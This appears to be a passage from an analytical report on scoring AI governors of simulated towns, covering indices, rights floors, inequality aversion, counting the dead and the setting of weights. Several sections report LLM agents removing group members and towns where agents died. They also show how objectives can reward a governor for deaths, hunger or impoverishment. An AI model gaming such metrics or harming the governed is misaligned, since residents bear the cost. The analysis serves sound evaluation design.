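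Defenders of dashboards answer that a single figure hides this weighing. A town that scored 0.57 on all four indicators would get the same arithmetic mean as the Gemini town, and a reader who saw only the mean would not know which town had many thieves and arsonists. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed responses to the UN report, found that some commentators think an index is necessary to compete with GDP, while others fear that reducing well-being to one figure would defeat the purpose of replacing GDP. Akkil and colleagues kept their eleven indicators apart for a similar reason. They also report three separate figures for social life, because the Claude town had an average number of bonds but used only five of the 20 available types of relationship.

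An index can also show something that readers could not work out from a dashboard's separate figures. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe work at the European Commission that pairs a 50-indicator dashboard with several summary indices. In one experimental comparison, American households had higher average incomes than European ones in every year from 2000 to 2022. But when the researchers adjusted for life expectancy and for inequality in lifespans and incomes, the European Union overtook the United States in about 2010. The result depends on how much the researchers assume a society dislikes inequality, and they have to state that assumption openly.

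Fleurbaey thinks an index should come with a dashboard, because when an index falls everyone wants to know which component pulled it down. Egalitarians, libertarians, meritocrats and utilitarians disagree about what makes a society good, so he thinks each group should have an index built on its own principles, with a dashboard to explain it. He has a stake in the outcome, since he advised the UN panel and helped to write the paper behind its second option. Still, his proposal suits the evaluation of AI governors well. If a governor scores best on every reasonable index, the disagreement about principles doesn't affect the verdict, but if it scores best on only one, the evaluator should say whose principles it satisfies.

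As a compromise, Alkire and colleagues propose three measures based on counting, one each for acute poverty, moderate poverty and well-being. This reduces the number of figures without letting a gain in average well-being offset a rise in acute poverty.

Whether to combine the dimensions also depends on how the score will be used. An evaluator deciding whether to deploy a governor can read a dashboard and several indices. Most training methods need a single reward, so a developer who trains a governor on a dashboard usually has to combine its indicators, and should publish the formula.

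### Rights as floors

In all of these means except the minimum, enough of one good thing can make up for a loss of another, which is unacceptable for some losses. Suppose a governor tortures one resident in every 10,000, and an indicator for freedom from torture scores it 0.9999. In a geometric mean of four indicators, the torture would lower the score by less than 0.003%, and a trivial improvement in tool use would cancel it out. The minimum is no better, because the torture wouldn't affect it as long as any other indicator was lower than 0.9999.

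With a floor, the evaluator first checks whether the governor has met each minimum, and only then compares scores on everything else. If keeping all ten agents alive is a floor, the Claude and Gemini towns pass and the other two fail. The Gemini town then ranks above the Mixed town whichever mean is used and wherever the crime goalpost is set, which removes the most fragile result in the table.

Floors also have problems. A floor for safety would probably exclude the Gemini town too. The more floors there are, the fewer governors pass all of them. None that fail should be deployed, so the evaluator needs to compare them only for research, and can do so by listing which floors each one missed and by how much. A governor that just misses a floor can also rank below one that just meets it, even if their residents live almost identically. And if meeting a floor takes priority over everything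 else, a poor town might have to spend its whole budget on the last resident below that floor.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts the human rights law principle of progressive realisation, under which assessors consider a government's resources before judging whether it has met its obligations. Samans and colleagues add that states have minimum core obligations to provide everyone with the essentials, and that economic policy should prioritise these obligations. An evaluator can apply the same distinction. A governor needs no resources to obey a ban on torture, so that floor should be absolute. The food a governor can provide depends on supplies, so the evaluator should set that floor at what a competent governor could have achieved with the same harvest.

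The expert group's dashboard has five indicators for peace, human rights and respect for the planet, including deaths in conflict and the share of people who have experienced discrimination. But the group says that forced disappearances, torture, extrajudicial killings and crimes against humanity "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and it also calls for qualitative monitoring and strong institutional safeguards. One reason to doubt such metrics is that perpetrators hide the evidence, so a count of disappearances may be lowest where the secret police are most effective.

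The dashboard also has no indicator for whether people can vote, protest or criticise their rulers. Its closest indicators are satisfaction with public services and confidence in the civil service. Many participants in the group's consultations warned against politically sensitive indicators, which may explain the gap. A governor that fed, housed and protected its residents but silenced them could score well on all 31 indicators. An evaluator who adopts the UN list for an AI governor should therefore add a floor for political voice.

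The evaluator's file should contain written findings on torture, disappearances and killings by the authorities, made by investigators who do not answer to the governor. These investigators need access to detention sites and to the families of missing people. A governor that ordered or knowingly allowed even one confirmed case should fail, whatever its index score.

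## Combining people: averages, the worst-off and the dead

A governor can meet every floor and still leave well-being very unequal. To compare it with another governor, the evaluator needs a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into a single figure. Fleurbaey's point that consistent choices amount to a ranking applies to combining people as well as combining dimensions, so the dispute is over which ranking to use.

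Suppose an evaluator scores the lives of ten people in each of two towns from 0 to 10. In town A, everyone scores 6. In town B, eight people score 8 and two score 1.

### Three ways to add people up

Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, so they prefer town B, by 66 to 60 in total or 6.6 to 6 on average. They argue that a gain is worth the same whoever receives it, and that any other rule makes some people's happiness count for less. In a thought experiment from the economist John Harsanyi, someone must pick a town without knowing which resident they will become, with an equal chance of being each one. That person would expect a better life in town B.

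An extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so utilitarians often favour moving money to the poor. But they give no extra weight to the poor person's well-being itself. According to Fleurbaey, British guidance on cost-benefit analysis takes the same approach, as did the American guidance under President Biden.

Critics reply that adding up people's scores treats those people as if they were parts of one person. A person can reasonably accept a painful week for the sake of a good year, because the same person experiences both. But the two residents of town B who are at 1 don't benefit from the other eight being at 8.

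Prioritarians think a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who set out this view in the 1990s, contrasted it with valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, then a governor who lowers the eight people at 8 to 1 does something good in one way, although nobody benefits. On a prioritarian score, that change only makes things worse. On the Gini coefficient, a town with everyone at 1 gets a perfect 0. Prioritarianism's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much more the badly-off should count.

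A third view ranks societies by their worst-off members, which puts town A ahead by 6 to 1. Its best-known defender is John Rawls, although he applied it to primary goods and a society's basic institutions rather than to well-being scores. Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society, and could not estimate the odds, would protect themselves against the worst outcome. A governor that follows this rule can defend its choices even to the worst-off resident. But the rule ranks a town with one person at 1.1 and nine at 2 above a town with one person at 1 and nine at 10, which few people would accept.

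### A number for inequality aversion

One formula covers all three views:

W = ((1/n) × Σ u^(1−r))^(1/(1−r))

Here *u* is each person's well-being, *n* is the number of people and *r* is inequality aversion, which sets how much extra weight a gain to a badly-off person gets. W is the generalised mean from the last section, taken over people instead of dimensions, with *r* equal to 1 − *p*. It is the ordinary average at *r* = 0 and the geometric mean at *r* = 1, and it approaches the well-being of the worst-off person as *r* grows.

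W, called the equally-distributed equivalent, is the level of well-being that would make the society as good as it is now if everyone had it. For town B at *r* = 0.5, the evaluator averages the square roots of the ten scores, which gives (8 × 2.83 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 2.46, and squares the result to get 6.07.

| Inequality aversion *r* | Town A | Town B | Value of a small gain at 1, compared with one at 8 |
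|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.60 | the same |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.07 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 6 | 5.28 | 8 times |
| 2 | 6 | 3.33 | 64 times |

Town B wins at the two lower settings and loses at the two higher ones. The ranking switches at an *r* of about 0.55, where a small gain to someone at 1 counts about three times as much as the same gain to someone at 8. Most people have no opinion about *r*, but many could say whether three times as much is too much or too little. An evaluator should therefore publish W for several values of *r*, along with the value at which the ranking of two governors switches.

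The gap between W and the average measures how much inequality lowers a town's score. At *r* = 1, town B's average of 6.6 gives the same W as a town where everyone has 5.28, so inequality lowers its score by a fifth.

The formula doesn't specify what *u* should measure, and that choice can matter more than the choice of *r*. Fleurbaey describes a libertarian version in which *u* is the share of market income that a person keeps after tax. By that measure, the worst-off person in a country may be a heavily taxed millionaire.

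### When deaths improve the figures

If the two worst-off people in town B die, the town's average rises from 6.6 to 8. The survivors are all at 8, so W is 8 at every value of *r*, and town B now beats town A on all three views. Raising *r* makes the problem worse, because the two deaths add 1.4 to W at *r* = 0 but 4.67 at *r* = 2. The formulas that give the most weight to the badly-off therefore also raise W the most when those people die.

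*Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) found the same fault in all the commonly used poverty measures, which fall when a poor person dies. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that average utilitarianism "cannot escape recommending the death of all those below the social mean". The Alkire-Foster measure M0 has the fault too. In the earlier example of two towns with the same dashboard, the death of Town 1's most deprived resident would have improved the town's M0 from 0.18 to 0.11.

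Baland and Decerf estimate in *Too Young to Die* that leaving out premature deaths understated total deprivation in the world by at least 30% in 2014. Including those deaths substantially changed the ranking of countries and can turn an apparent improvement over time into a decline.

Akkil and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of credits in the simulated towns among survivors only, leaving out the two towns where no agents survived. The coefficient was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the Mixed town, just under the 0.60 that the researchers treat as a sign of substantial concentration. Including the Mixed town's seven dead agents with no credits raises its coefficient to 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.59), or about 0.88. The maximum for ten agents is 0.9.

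Adding up well-being instead of averaging it avoids that problem, since town B's total falls from 66 to 64 when the two people die. But a total rewards a governor for increasing the population. A town of 61 people at 1 would outscore town A's ten people at 6, even though everyone in it is much worse off. Parfit called a more general version of this result the "Repugnant Conclusion". It is a practical worry in simulations such as *Emergence World*, where agents can vote to create new agents.

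### How to count the dead and the removed

Kanbur and Mukherjee solve this by keeping the dead in the calculation. They include everyone born in the past 80 years or so, which they take as a normal lifespan, whether or not the person is still alive. Each person who died early gets an imputed income for the missing years. If that income equals what the person earned when alive, the death leaves measured poverty unchanged, and if it is lower, the death increases measured poverty.

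They illustrate this with two imaginary populations and a lifespan of 100. In one, 20% of people are poor and die at 50. In the other, 15% are poor and die at 30. The poor have just enough to live on while alive and nothing afterwards. Counting heads makes the second population look better, but counting the missing years reverses the order:

20% × 50/100 = 10%

15% × 70/100 = 10.5%

Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that the choice of lifespan can change a ranking. In this example, only a lifespan above 110 years could change it.

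An evaluator can adapt the method by fixing the list of residents when the governor takes over. Everyone on the list stays in the calculation until the test ends, and each person's score is an average over the whole period, with zero for any time after death. Suppose town B's two worst-off people die halfway through the test. Each then averages 0.5, and W falls as it should:

| Inequality aversion *r* | Everyone lives | Two die, survivors only | Two die, everyone counted |
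|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.60 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 0.5 | 6.07 | 8 | 5.78 |
| 1 | 5.28 | 8 | 4.59 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 8 | 2.00 |

Scoring death as zero assumes that no life on the scale is worse than being dead. Some people will reject that assumption, but leaving out the dead requires a stranger one. Ordinary poverty measures implicitly treat death as preferable to poverty, according to a seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute.

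Zeros cause the same problem here as in a geometric mean of dimensions. If someone dies on the first day, W is zero at any *r* of 1 or more, and replacing the zero with a small positive number makes the result depend on that number. With nine people at 8 and one early death, W at *r* = 2 is 0.9 if the dead person counts as 0.1 and 3.2 if they count as 0.5. It is safer to use an *r* of 1 or more only for comparisons without early deaths, and to always report the number of deaths separately.

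Some deaths are not the governor's fault. In a real population, using a normal lifespan as the baseline keeps deaths in old age from counting against the governor. In a simulation, the evaluator can restart the run under other governors and compare the deaths.

People who leave need different treatment. For migrants, Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest filling in the missing years with an income exactly at the poverty line, so that leaving neither raises nor lowers measured poverty. That is reasonable for someone who moves by choice, but it is too generous to a governor that expels people, because a destitute person would count as having escaped poverty on the day of the expulsion. The evaluator should try to trace people the governor removes and score the lives they actually lead. Anyone it cannot trace should count as dead until there is evidence otherwise. The same applies to prisoners,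 whom household surveys usually miss.

### Combining each person's dimensions first

Well-being has several dimensions, so the evaluator also has to choose whether to combine dimensions or people first. An index that starts from each dimension's average has the same blind spot as the dashboard of the two earlier towns: it can't show whether hardships fall on the same people. Two pairs of people with scores for food and health show how the order of the steps affects the result:

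| | Person 1: food, health | Person 2: food, health | Average food | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Pair Y | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 5 | 5 |

Adjusting each dimension for inequality does not distinguish the two pairs, because each dimension has one score of 9 and one score of 1 in both. The inequality-adjusted Human Development Index has this limitation because its figures for health, schooling and income come from different sources, so they cannot be used to identify who lacks all three.

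Averaging each person's scores first gives 9 and 1 in pair X, and 5 and 5 in pair Y. At *r* = 1, W is then 3 for pair X and 5 for pair Y. If the evaluator instead uses a geometric mean for both steps, both pairs score 3, and the difference disappears again. Concentrating hardships on one person lowers the score only if the formula penalises inequality between people more than it penalises imbalance within one person's life. When the mean within each life is geometric, *r* therefore has to be above 1. At *r* = 2, pair X scores 1.8 and pair Y scores 3.

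Fleurbaey suggests expressing each person's well-being in terms of a single dimension, such as income. Suppose a person earns £20,000 and is in poor health, and people like them consider poor health as bad as losing 45% of their income. The evaluator would record them as having £11,000 and good health. The method allows different people to value health differently, but someone has to decide what level of health counts as good.

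### What AI planners have maximised

Several research teams have given AI systems a formula for the welfare of a whole population. The best-known early example is a tax planner from Salesforce. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated economy in which software agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses to earn coins, while the planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket. Agents and planner learn together by trial and error. Each agent is rewarded for how well it does for itself, and the planner is rewarded for equality multiplied by productivity.

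The planner's taxes scored 16% higher on that product than taxes set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner set a higher top rate and paid larger subsidies to low earners. The agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods, but the planner's schedule still performed well. In a test with paid human participants, the schedule roughly matched Saez's on the product and did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

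The later version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), also tests the planner in simple one-step economies, where it found the tax policy that economists had already shown to be optimal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the planner in the 2022 journal version improved on Saez by 12% on the product and 8% on a weighted sum of utilities in a world of four agents. The survey adds that the ranking of tax policies depends on which welfare function the researchers choose.

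The product doesn't count how hard people work for their income. It is also subject to the survivorship trap, even though it uses total output rather than an average. If town B's well-being scores were incomes, its Gini coefficient would be 0.17 and its score would be 66 × 0.83, or about 55, below town A's 60. After its two poorest residents died, the Gini coefficient would be 0 and the score would be 64, above town A's. Agents could not die in the Salesforce economy, so the planner could not exploit this. A developer who reused the objective in a world where agents can die would reward the governor for deaths.

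*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models for both the workers and the planner. A hundred simulated workers, with skills and backgrounds based on US census data, chose how many hours to work. The planner adjusted seven tax brackets once per simulated tax year, and everyone received an equal share of the revenue. It aimed to maximise the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's pre-tax income. By that measure, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the actual US rates, while a version of Saez's schedule that the researchers tuned by trying many small changes scored 114% higher.

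Dividing by income gives low earners more weight, but it can also reward a planner for making people poorer. Ignoring tax and effort, a worker whose utility is 2 × (√income − 1) has a utility of 18 at an income of 100 and adds 18 ÷ 100 = 0.18 to the score. If income falls to 25, utility drops to 8, but the worker adds 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32. Karten and colleagues report that the spread of incomes before tax stayed stable, so their planner probably gained little this way. W avoids the problem because its weights depend on well-being and it rises whenever anyone's well-being does.

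A smaller experiment let three workers elect the planner. Two of them repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third's utility stayed about 25% below theirs. An evaluator who reported only total utility would have missed this gap.

Language models allocated tasks unequally in the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, which multiplies fairness by efficiency. Of the 20 models, 15 scored lower on fairness than a simple rule that gave each task to one of the six recipients, out of 12, with the best returns so far. The models that did best on general conversation tended to rely on recipients' initial ability ratings instead of their results, so a recipient with a poor rating had less chance to prove it wrong.

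The models' preference for efficiency, which Shi and colleagues call utilitarian, was closer to maximising output. If tasks are welfare, as their benchmark assumes, and a task is worth more to a recipient who has few, a utilitarian would spread the tasks out. The score also gives no special weight to a recipient who gets no work, beyond the effect on the Gini coefficient.

### Laws that remove people

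*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies agents that write their own laws. Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The agents propose laws as short computer programs, software tests each program on a copy of the world, and the agents vote. Laws that pass run automatically in every later round. They can limit catches, share out savings or remove an agent from the group.

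Rehm's main measure of success is whether a group lasts all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Removing an agent by law does not count as a loss. When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Only one of 40 self-governing groups succeeded in that setting.

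Two changes helped in the harshest setting. Eleven of 40 groups succeeded when the models could reason at length before acting, and the same number succeeded when groups started with a shared reserve of 100 units. But all 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the 11 with a reserve kept all five. If groups that removed members counted as failures, the success rates would be 0% and 25%. Of the 200 agents in each set of runs, about 33 reached the end with extended reasoning and 56 with the reserve.

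The study's inequality figures, which cover each agent's total catch, are even more misleading, because an evaluator who looked for equality would have chosen the groups that all failed. In the harshest setting, groups running on GPT-5.4 Mini had a Gini coefficient of only 0.02, and all five collapsed after seven rounds. With extended reasoning, three of five groups succeeded, but the Gini coefficient rose to 0.21.

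The agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. Across the three settings, 16.9% of proposals had a preview that named an agent to be removed, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of limits on fishing. Rehm then took one law from the logs and showed voters different versions of it. The share of votes in favour was 8% when the preview named the agent to be removed and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, even though most voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes.

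If the choice were between removing one agent and letting all five starve, all the views above would allow the removal, and the utilitarian and prioritarian views would require it. The agents' choice was rarely that simple. In the harshest setting, 91 of the 118 removal bills that named their victims would have removed at least two agents at once, more than were necessary with a full lake. Where there was a reserve, it could be used to save everybody.

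Voters also responded more to procedural rules than to the harm of removal. Support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when voters learned that it would not survive, but by 28 points when they learned that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. A social welfare function takes only people's welfare as input, so it cannot account for a missing warning or hearing. The evaluator therefore needs a separate record of who proposed each removal, whether the ballot named the person, and whether that person had a chance to contest the removal.

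## Who sets the weights

The town comparisons so far weighted every indicator equally, mostly because no other choice was easier to defend. The weights determine how much of one good thing a governor can give up for another without losing points. Whoever sets them decides much of what counts as governing well, and the governor, its developer and the people it governs could each want to set them.

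### Weights as prices

A weight works like a price. Economists call the amount of one thing that makes up for a small loss of another the marginal rate of substitution. For the Human Development Index (HDI), a little calculus gives the yearly income per person that makes up for losing a year of life expectancy:

value of a year = (health weight ÷ income weight) × y × ln(y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

In this formula, *y* is income per head in dollars, *L* is life expectancy, ln is the natural logarithm, and 100 and 20 are the lower goalposts. The HDI weights health and income equally, so the first fraction is 1. A year of life is worth about $150 in a country with an income of $2,000 and a life expectancy of 60, and about $5,200 in a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80. If UNDP doubled the weight on health relative to income, both values would double.

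Equal weights alone don't determine how much income a year of life is worth. Under the arithmetic mean that the HDI used until 2010, with the same weights and goalposts, a year of life would be worth about 10% of income everywhere, or $204 in the poorer country. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) shows that the trade-off depends on the ratio of the weights, how the evaluator rescales each indicator and the type of mean. So asking people how "important" health is doesn't reveal what they would give up for it.

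Ravallion's figure of 51 cents for a year of life in Zimbabwe also came from equal weights. He found that switching to a geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. Francisco Rodríguez defended the index, arguing that such prices were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was "incorrect". Ravallion replied on the NYU DRI blog that Rodríguez had also faulted the old HDI for its constant trade-offs, which implies that trade-offs matter in the new index too.

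### The price of order in four towns

The same reasoning applies to the simulated towns. Each score in the table is a weighted arithmetic mean of a town's four rescaled indicators from the earlier comparison. Absence of crime has a weight of *w*, and survival, social bonds and shared tool use split the rest equally. The second column shows how many crimes a town would have to prevent to make up for one more death.

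| Weight on order, *w* | Crimes that offset one death | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.45 | 29 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 23 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

If order gets a weight above about 0.35, the Mixed town overtakes the Gemini town. Above 0.41, the GPT-5-mini town, where everyone died, also overtakes the Gemini town, where everyone survived. Above 0.46, the GPT-5-mini town passes the Mixed town as well and comes second. If order gets less than about 0.05, the Gemini town takes first place from the Claude town.

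An evaluator should ask people about concrete trade-offs, such as whether preventing 29 crimes is worth a life, because many could answer that but few could say whether order deserves a weight of 0.25 or 0.45.

An evaluator can also give order a high weight by accident. Suppose the evaluator splits the crime indicator into three, for theft, assault and arson, and weights all six indicators equally. Order now has half the total weight, and if the three new indicators give scores similar to the old one, the dead town comes second. A floor for survival would prevent that ranking.

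### Weights from the data

Decancq and Lugo divide methods of setting weights into three classes. Data-driven methods calculate weights from how people or countries fare. Normative methods rely on someone's judgment of what matters. Hybrid methods combine data with what the people concerned say or show they value.

Data-driven weights look impartial because nobody has to state a preference. The best-known technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation between cases. It helps when several indicators measure nearly the same thing, since equal weights would count that thing several times. But it gives little weight to an indicator that doesn't move with the others, so having a say would count for little if it were unrelated to income and health.

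The four towns are too few for a serious analysis, but they show how setting weights by principal component analysis can go badly wrong. Absence of crime is negatively correlated with survival, bonds and tool use, so the first principal component would give it a negative weight, and more crime would raise a town's score. Decancq and Lugo quote the economist Andrea Brandolini's warning against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task". They trace the difficulty to David Hume, who argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

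Another data-driven method gives more weight to rarer deprivations, on the theory that people mind a lack more when most of their neighbours don't share it. One version sets the weight on food equal to the share of people who have enough. An AI governor scored this way could improve its score by letting more people go hungry. If three residents in ten go hungry, food has a weight of 0.7 and hunger adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the town's deprivation score. If nine in ten go hungry, the weight falls to 0.1 and hunger adds only 0.09.

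### Weights from judgment

Equal weights are the most common normative choice. Their defenders say that the dimensions matter equally, or that nobody knows enough to rank them. When the economists Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire asked development researchers around the world to weight the parts of the HDI, their average weights were statistically indistinguishable from equal ones. Yet Chowdhury and Squire call equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Equal weighting is also only as neutral as the list of indicators, as the three crime indicators show.

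Panels of experts can set unequal weights. In one common technique, each expert distributes a fixed budget of points among the dimensions. The weights in a European index of active citizenship came from the median allocations of 27 experts. In another technique, experts compare two dimensions at a time and say which matters more and by how much. Experts know what the indicators measure, and their answers show how far they disagree. When 400 German experts from varied backgrounds weighted measures of air pollution, they largely agreed.

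However, agreement about air pollution is partly agreement about science. Experts have no comparable authority on whether safe streets are worth more than a free press, and whoever chooses the panel can determine the answer by choosing its members. Decancq and Lugo call the general problem paternalism, because some people's lives are scored using values they don't hold.

### Weights from the governed

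Hybrid methods are meant to avoid both problems. The most direct is to infer the weights from choices people make in a survey. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, collected over a million choices from 3,358 Americans on an online work platform, covering 126 aspects of well-being. Respondents first rated each aspect of their own lives from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from those levels, such as a few more points of happiness for their family or a few more points of respect for their culture's traditions.

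The health of one's children had the largest weight, 67 times the average. Other aspects of family life, financial stability and health typically had 5 to 20 times the average. Life satisfaction had only about twice the average, which counts against using it as the whole score, as Layard's school does. Weights varied far more within demographic groups than between them, so separate weights for the old and the young would capture little of the disagreement.

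The respondents were not representative of Americans, and their choices had no consequences. They may have wanted to look good, although Benjamin and colleagues found that social desirability explained only 15% of the variation in weights. A bigger problem for scoring a governor is that people were choosing for their own lives. Global public goods came in the bottom tenth of the list. In an earlier survey using this method, Americans also voted between policies for the whole country, and in those votes they gave high weight to political rights and compassion for the poor. An evaluator should ask people to choose as citizens as well as for themselves, and should repeat the survey, because people usually value something more after losing it.

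Researchers can also infer weights without asking anyone to make a trade-off. They collect life-satisfaction scores and fit an equation:

life satisfaction = b₁ × food + b₂ × health + b₃ × safety + … + error

Each coefficient estimates how much satisfaction rises with one indicator when the others stay the same, and the coefficients become the weights. The method uses what seems to affect people's lives instead of what they believe affects them. It works poorly when the indicators rise and fall together, because the equation can't separate their effects. The weights also reflect how people have adapted to their circumstances. For example, weights based on the gaps in flourishing between employed and unemployed people would make a job count about 17 times as much in the United States as in Kenya, and if people had got used to having no say, having a say might get no weight at all.

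A third option is to let each reader choose the weights. In 2011 the OECD launched the Better Life Index, a website where visitors rated how much each of 11 topics mattered to them and saw how countries ranked as a result. Nobody has to accept anyone else's values, and visitors learn how much the ranking depends on their own. But each visitor gets a separate ranking, and averaging their choices wouldn't represent the public, since visitors are self-selected. Importance ratings also don't show how much of one topic a visitor would give up for more of another.

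### Equivalent income, step by step

The methods so far mostly apply one set of weights to everybody. Equivalent income lets the weights differ from person to person. It is the income at which a person, given good health and other good conditions, would find life just as good as the one they have.

The evaluator first picks a reference level for everything except income, such as full health. Next, surveys or public deliberation establish how much income people would give up for better health. The evaluator then adjusts each person's income for their shortfall from the reference level. With income on a logarithmic scale and health scored from 0 to 1, the calculation is

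equivalent income = income × e^(−v × (1 − health))

where *v* is the weight the person puts on health relative to income. Suppose the person from the last section who earns £20,000 has a health score of 0.6 and a *v* of 1.5. Their equivalent income is 20,000 × e^(−0.6), or about £11,000. A neighbour with the same income and health who cares less about health, with a *v* of 0.5, has about £16,400. Finally, the evaluator combines everyone's equivalent incomes, with as much inequality aversion as seems right.

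The method respects people's own priorities without relying on their satisfaction scores, so a cheerful temperament doesn't make an ill person look well off. Fleurbaey considers it a great advantage that only relative weights matter. He recommends "good" or "normal" reference levels, so that the result measures what people lose by falling short of them.

Adapted preferences remain a problem. Someone who has given up hope of treatment may report a low *v*, which makes their illness look like a small loss. Political voice is even harder to weight, because many people would refuse to name an income that made up for losing it, and their refusal may be rational. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that findings on well-being make more sense without a universal currency of value. For example, people's reports of their well-being have at least three distinguishable components,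 and income predicts life satisfaction but not day-to-day happiness. If that is right, some weights don't exist until a survey creates them by forcing an answer. This is another reason to protect political voice with a floor.

### Testing whether the weights matter

Sometimes the choice of weights makes no difference. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, offer a simple test for indices that use a weighted arithmetic mean. They call a comparison fully robust if one country is at least as good as the other on every indicator. Otherwise, they calculate

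r = A ÷ (A + B)

where *A* is the winner's lead at the chosen weights and *B* is the loser's biggest lead on any single indicator. The result runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully robust.

With equal weights, the Gemini town leads the Mixed town by 0.069, but the Mixed town is ahead by 0.473 on absence of crime, so *r* is about 0.13. The ranking therefore holds as long as 87% of the weight stays where it was, wherever the other 13% goes. If it all goes to order, the weight on order rises to 0.25 × 0.87 + 0.13, or about 0.35, the switching point found earlier.

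The Gemini town's lead over the dead town has an *r* of only 0.21, and the Mixed town's lead over it has an *r* of 0.28. The Claude town's leads are more robust, with an *r* of just over 0.6 against the Gemini town, 0.74 against the Mixed town and 1 against the GPT-5-mini town.

The size of a lead is a poor guide to its robustness. In the HDI data for 2004, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead on all three dimensions, so its lead was fully robust, but Ireland's lead had an *r* of 0.14. Across all 177 countries, 69.7% of comparisons were fully robust. Among the top ten countries, where readers pay most attention to the order, only four of the 45 comparisons were.

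Weights matter less when the indicators rise and fall together, as Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013) prove in *Composite Indices*. Weights matter most when good results on one indicator come with bad results on others. Decancq and Lugo cite a study of 329 American metropolitan areas in which 59 could rank either first or last, depending on the weights. In the four towns, better order comes with worse results on everything else, so the weight on order has a large effect.

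People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, test whether rankings hold when each weight varies between an agreed minimum and maximum. Suppose residents agree only that survival deserves at least a quarter of the total weight and order at most two-fifths. The Gemini town then scores higher than the GPT-5-mini town under every permitted set of weights, but the ranking of the Gemini and Mixed towns still depends on which permitted weights are used.

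When a ranking depends on the weights, the evaluator should report the weight at which the ranking switches and the trade-off that weight implies. It also helps to report what share of the possible weightings favours each town. If all weightings are counted equally, the Gemini town beats the Mixed town under about 63% of them and beats the dead town under about 79%. These shares are not probabilities that one town is better, because there is no reason to treat all weightings as equally reasonable. If the switch falls within the range of weights that people find reasonable, the evaluator should report that there is no agreed ranking of the two governors.

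### Who may choose

The governor should not choose the weights. An established method that economists call "benefit of the doubt" scores each country with the weights that suit it best, so that no country can complain of being judged by someone else's values. If towns were scored this way, the GPT-5-mini town, which had no survivors, would score 0.997 with all the weight on absence of crime, nearly matching the best town. The Mixed town, which had three survivors, could score at most 0.82, with all the weight on tool use.

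Developers have a similar conflict of interest. Google could rank the Gemini town first by giving order almost no weight, and it could defend that choice with respectable arguments about survival and community. Developers can propose weights, but somebody else should approve them before anyone sees the results.

The governed have the best claim to set the weights, because they live with the consequences and because scoring their lives by their own values avoids paternalism. But they disagree, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A governor that controls the news can also influence what people ask for. Children can't take part in the choice, and neither can anyone the governor has killed or expelled.

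Given these problems, more than one group should help set the weights. A body independent of the governor can set floors and limits, and residents or their elected representatives can choose within them. An earlier version of Decancq and Lugo's survey gives three principles that suit this process: weights should be open to public scrutiny, take account of the trade-offs they create and respect people's preferences.

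### A rule trained to win votes

Developers can also skip weights and train a system to do whatever people vote for. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this. Four people played an investment game over ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then shared it out.

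The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and added a simple model of how those players voted. They then trained an AI system to design a sharing rule that would win the simulated players' votes. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
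| Each player gets back what their own contribution earned | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| Human referees, trained and paid by the vote | 62.4% |

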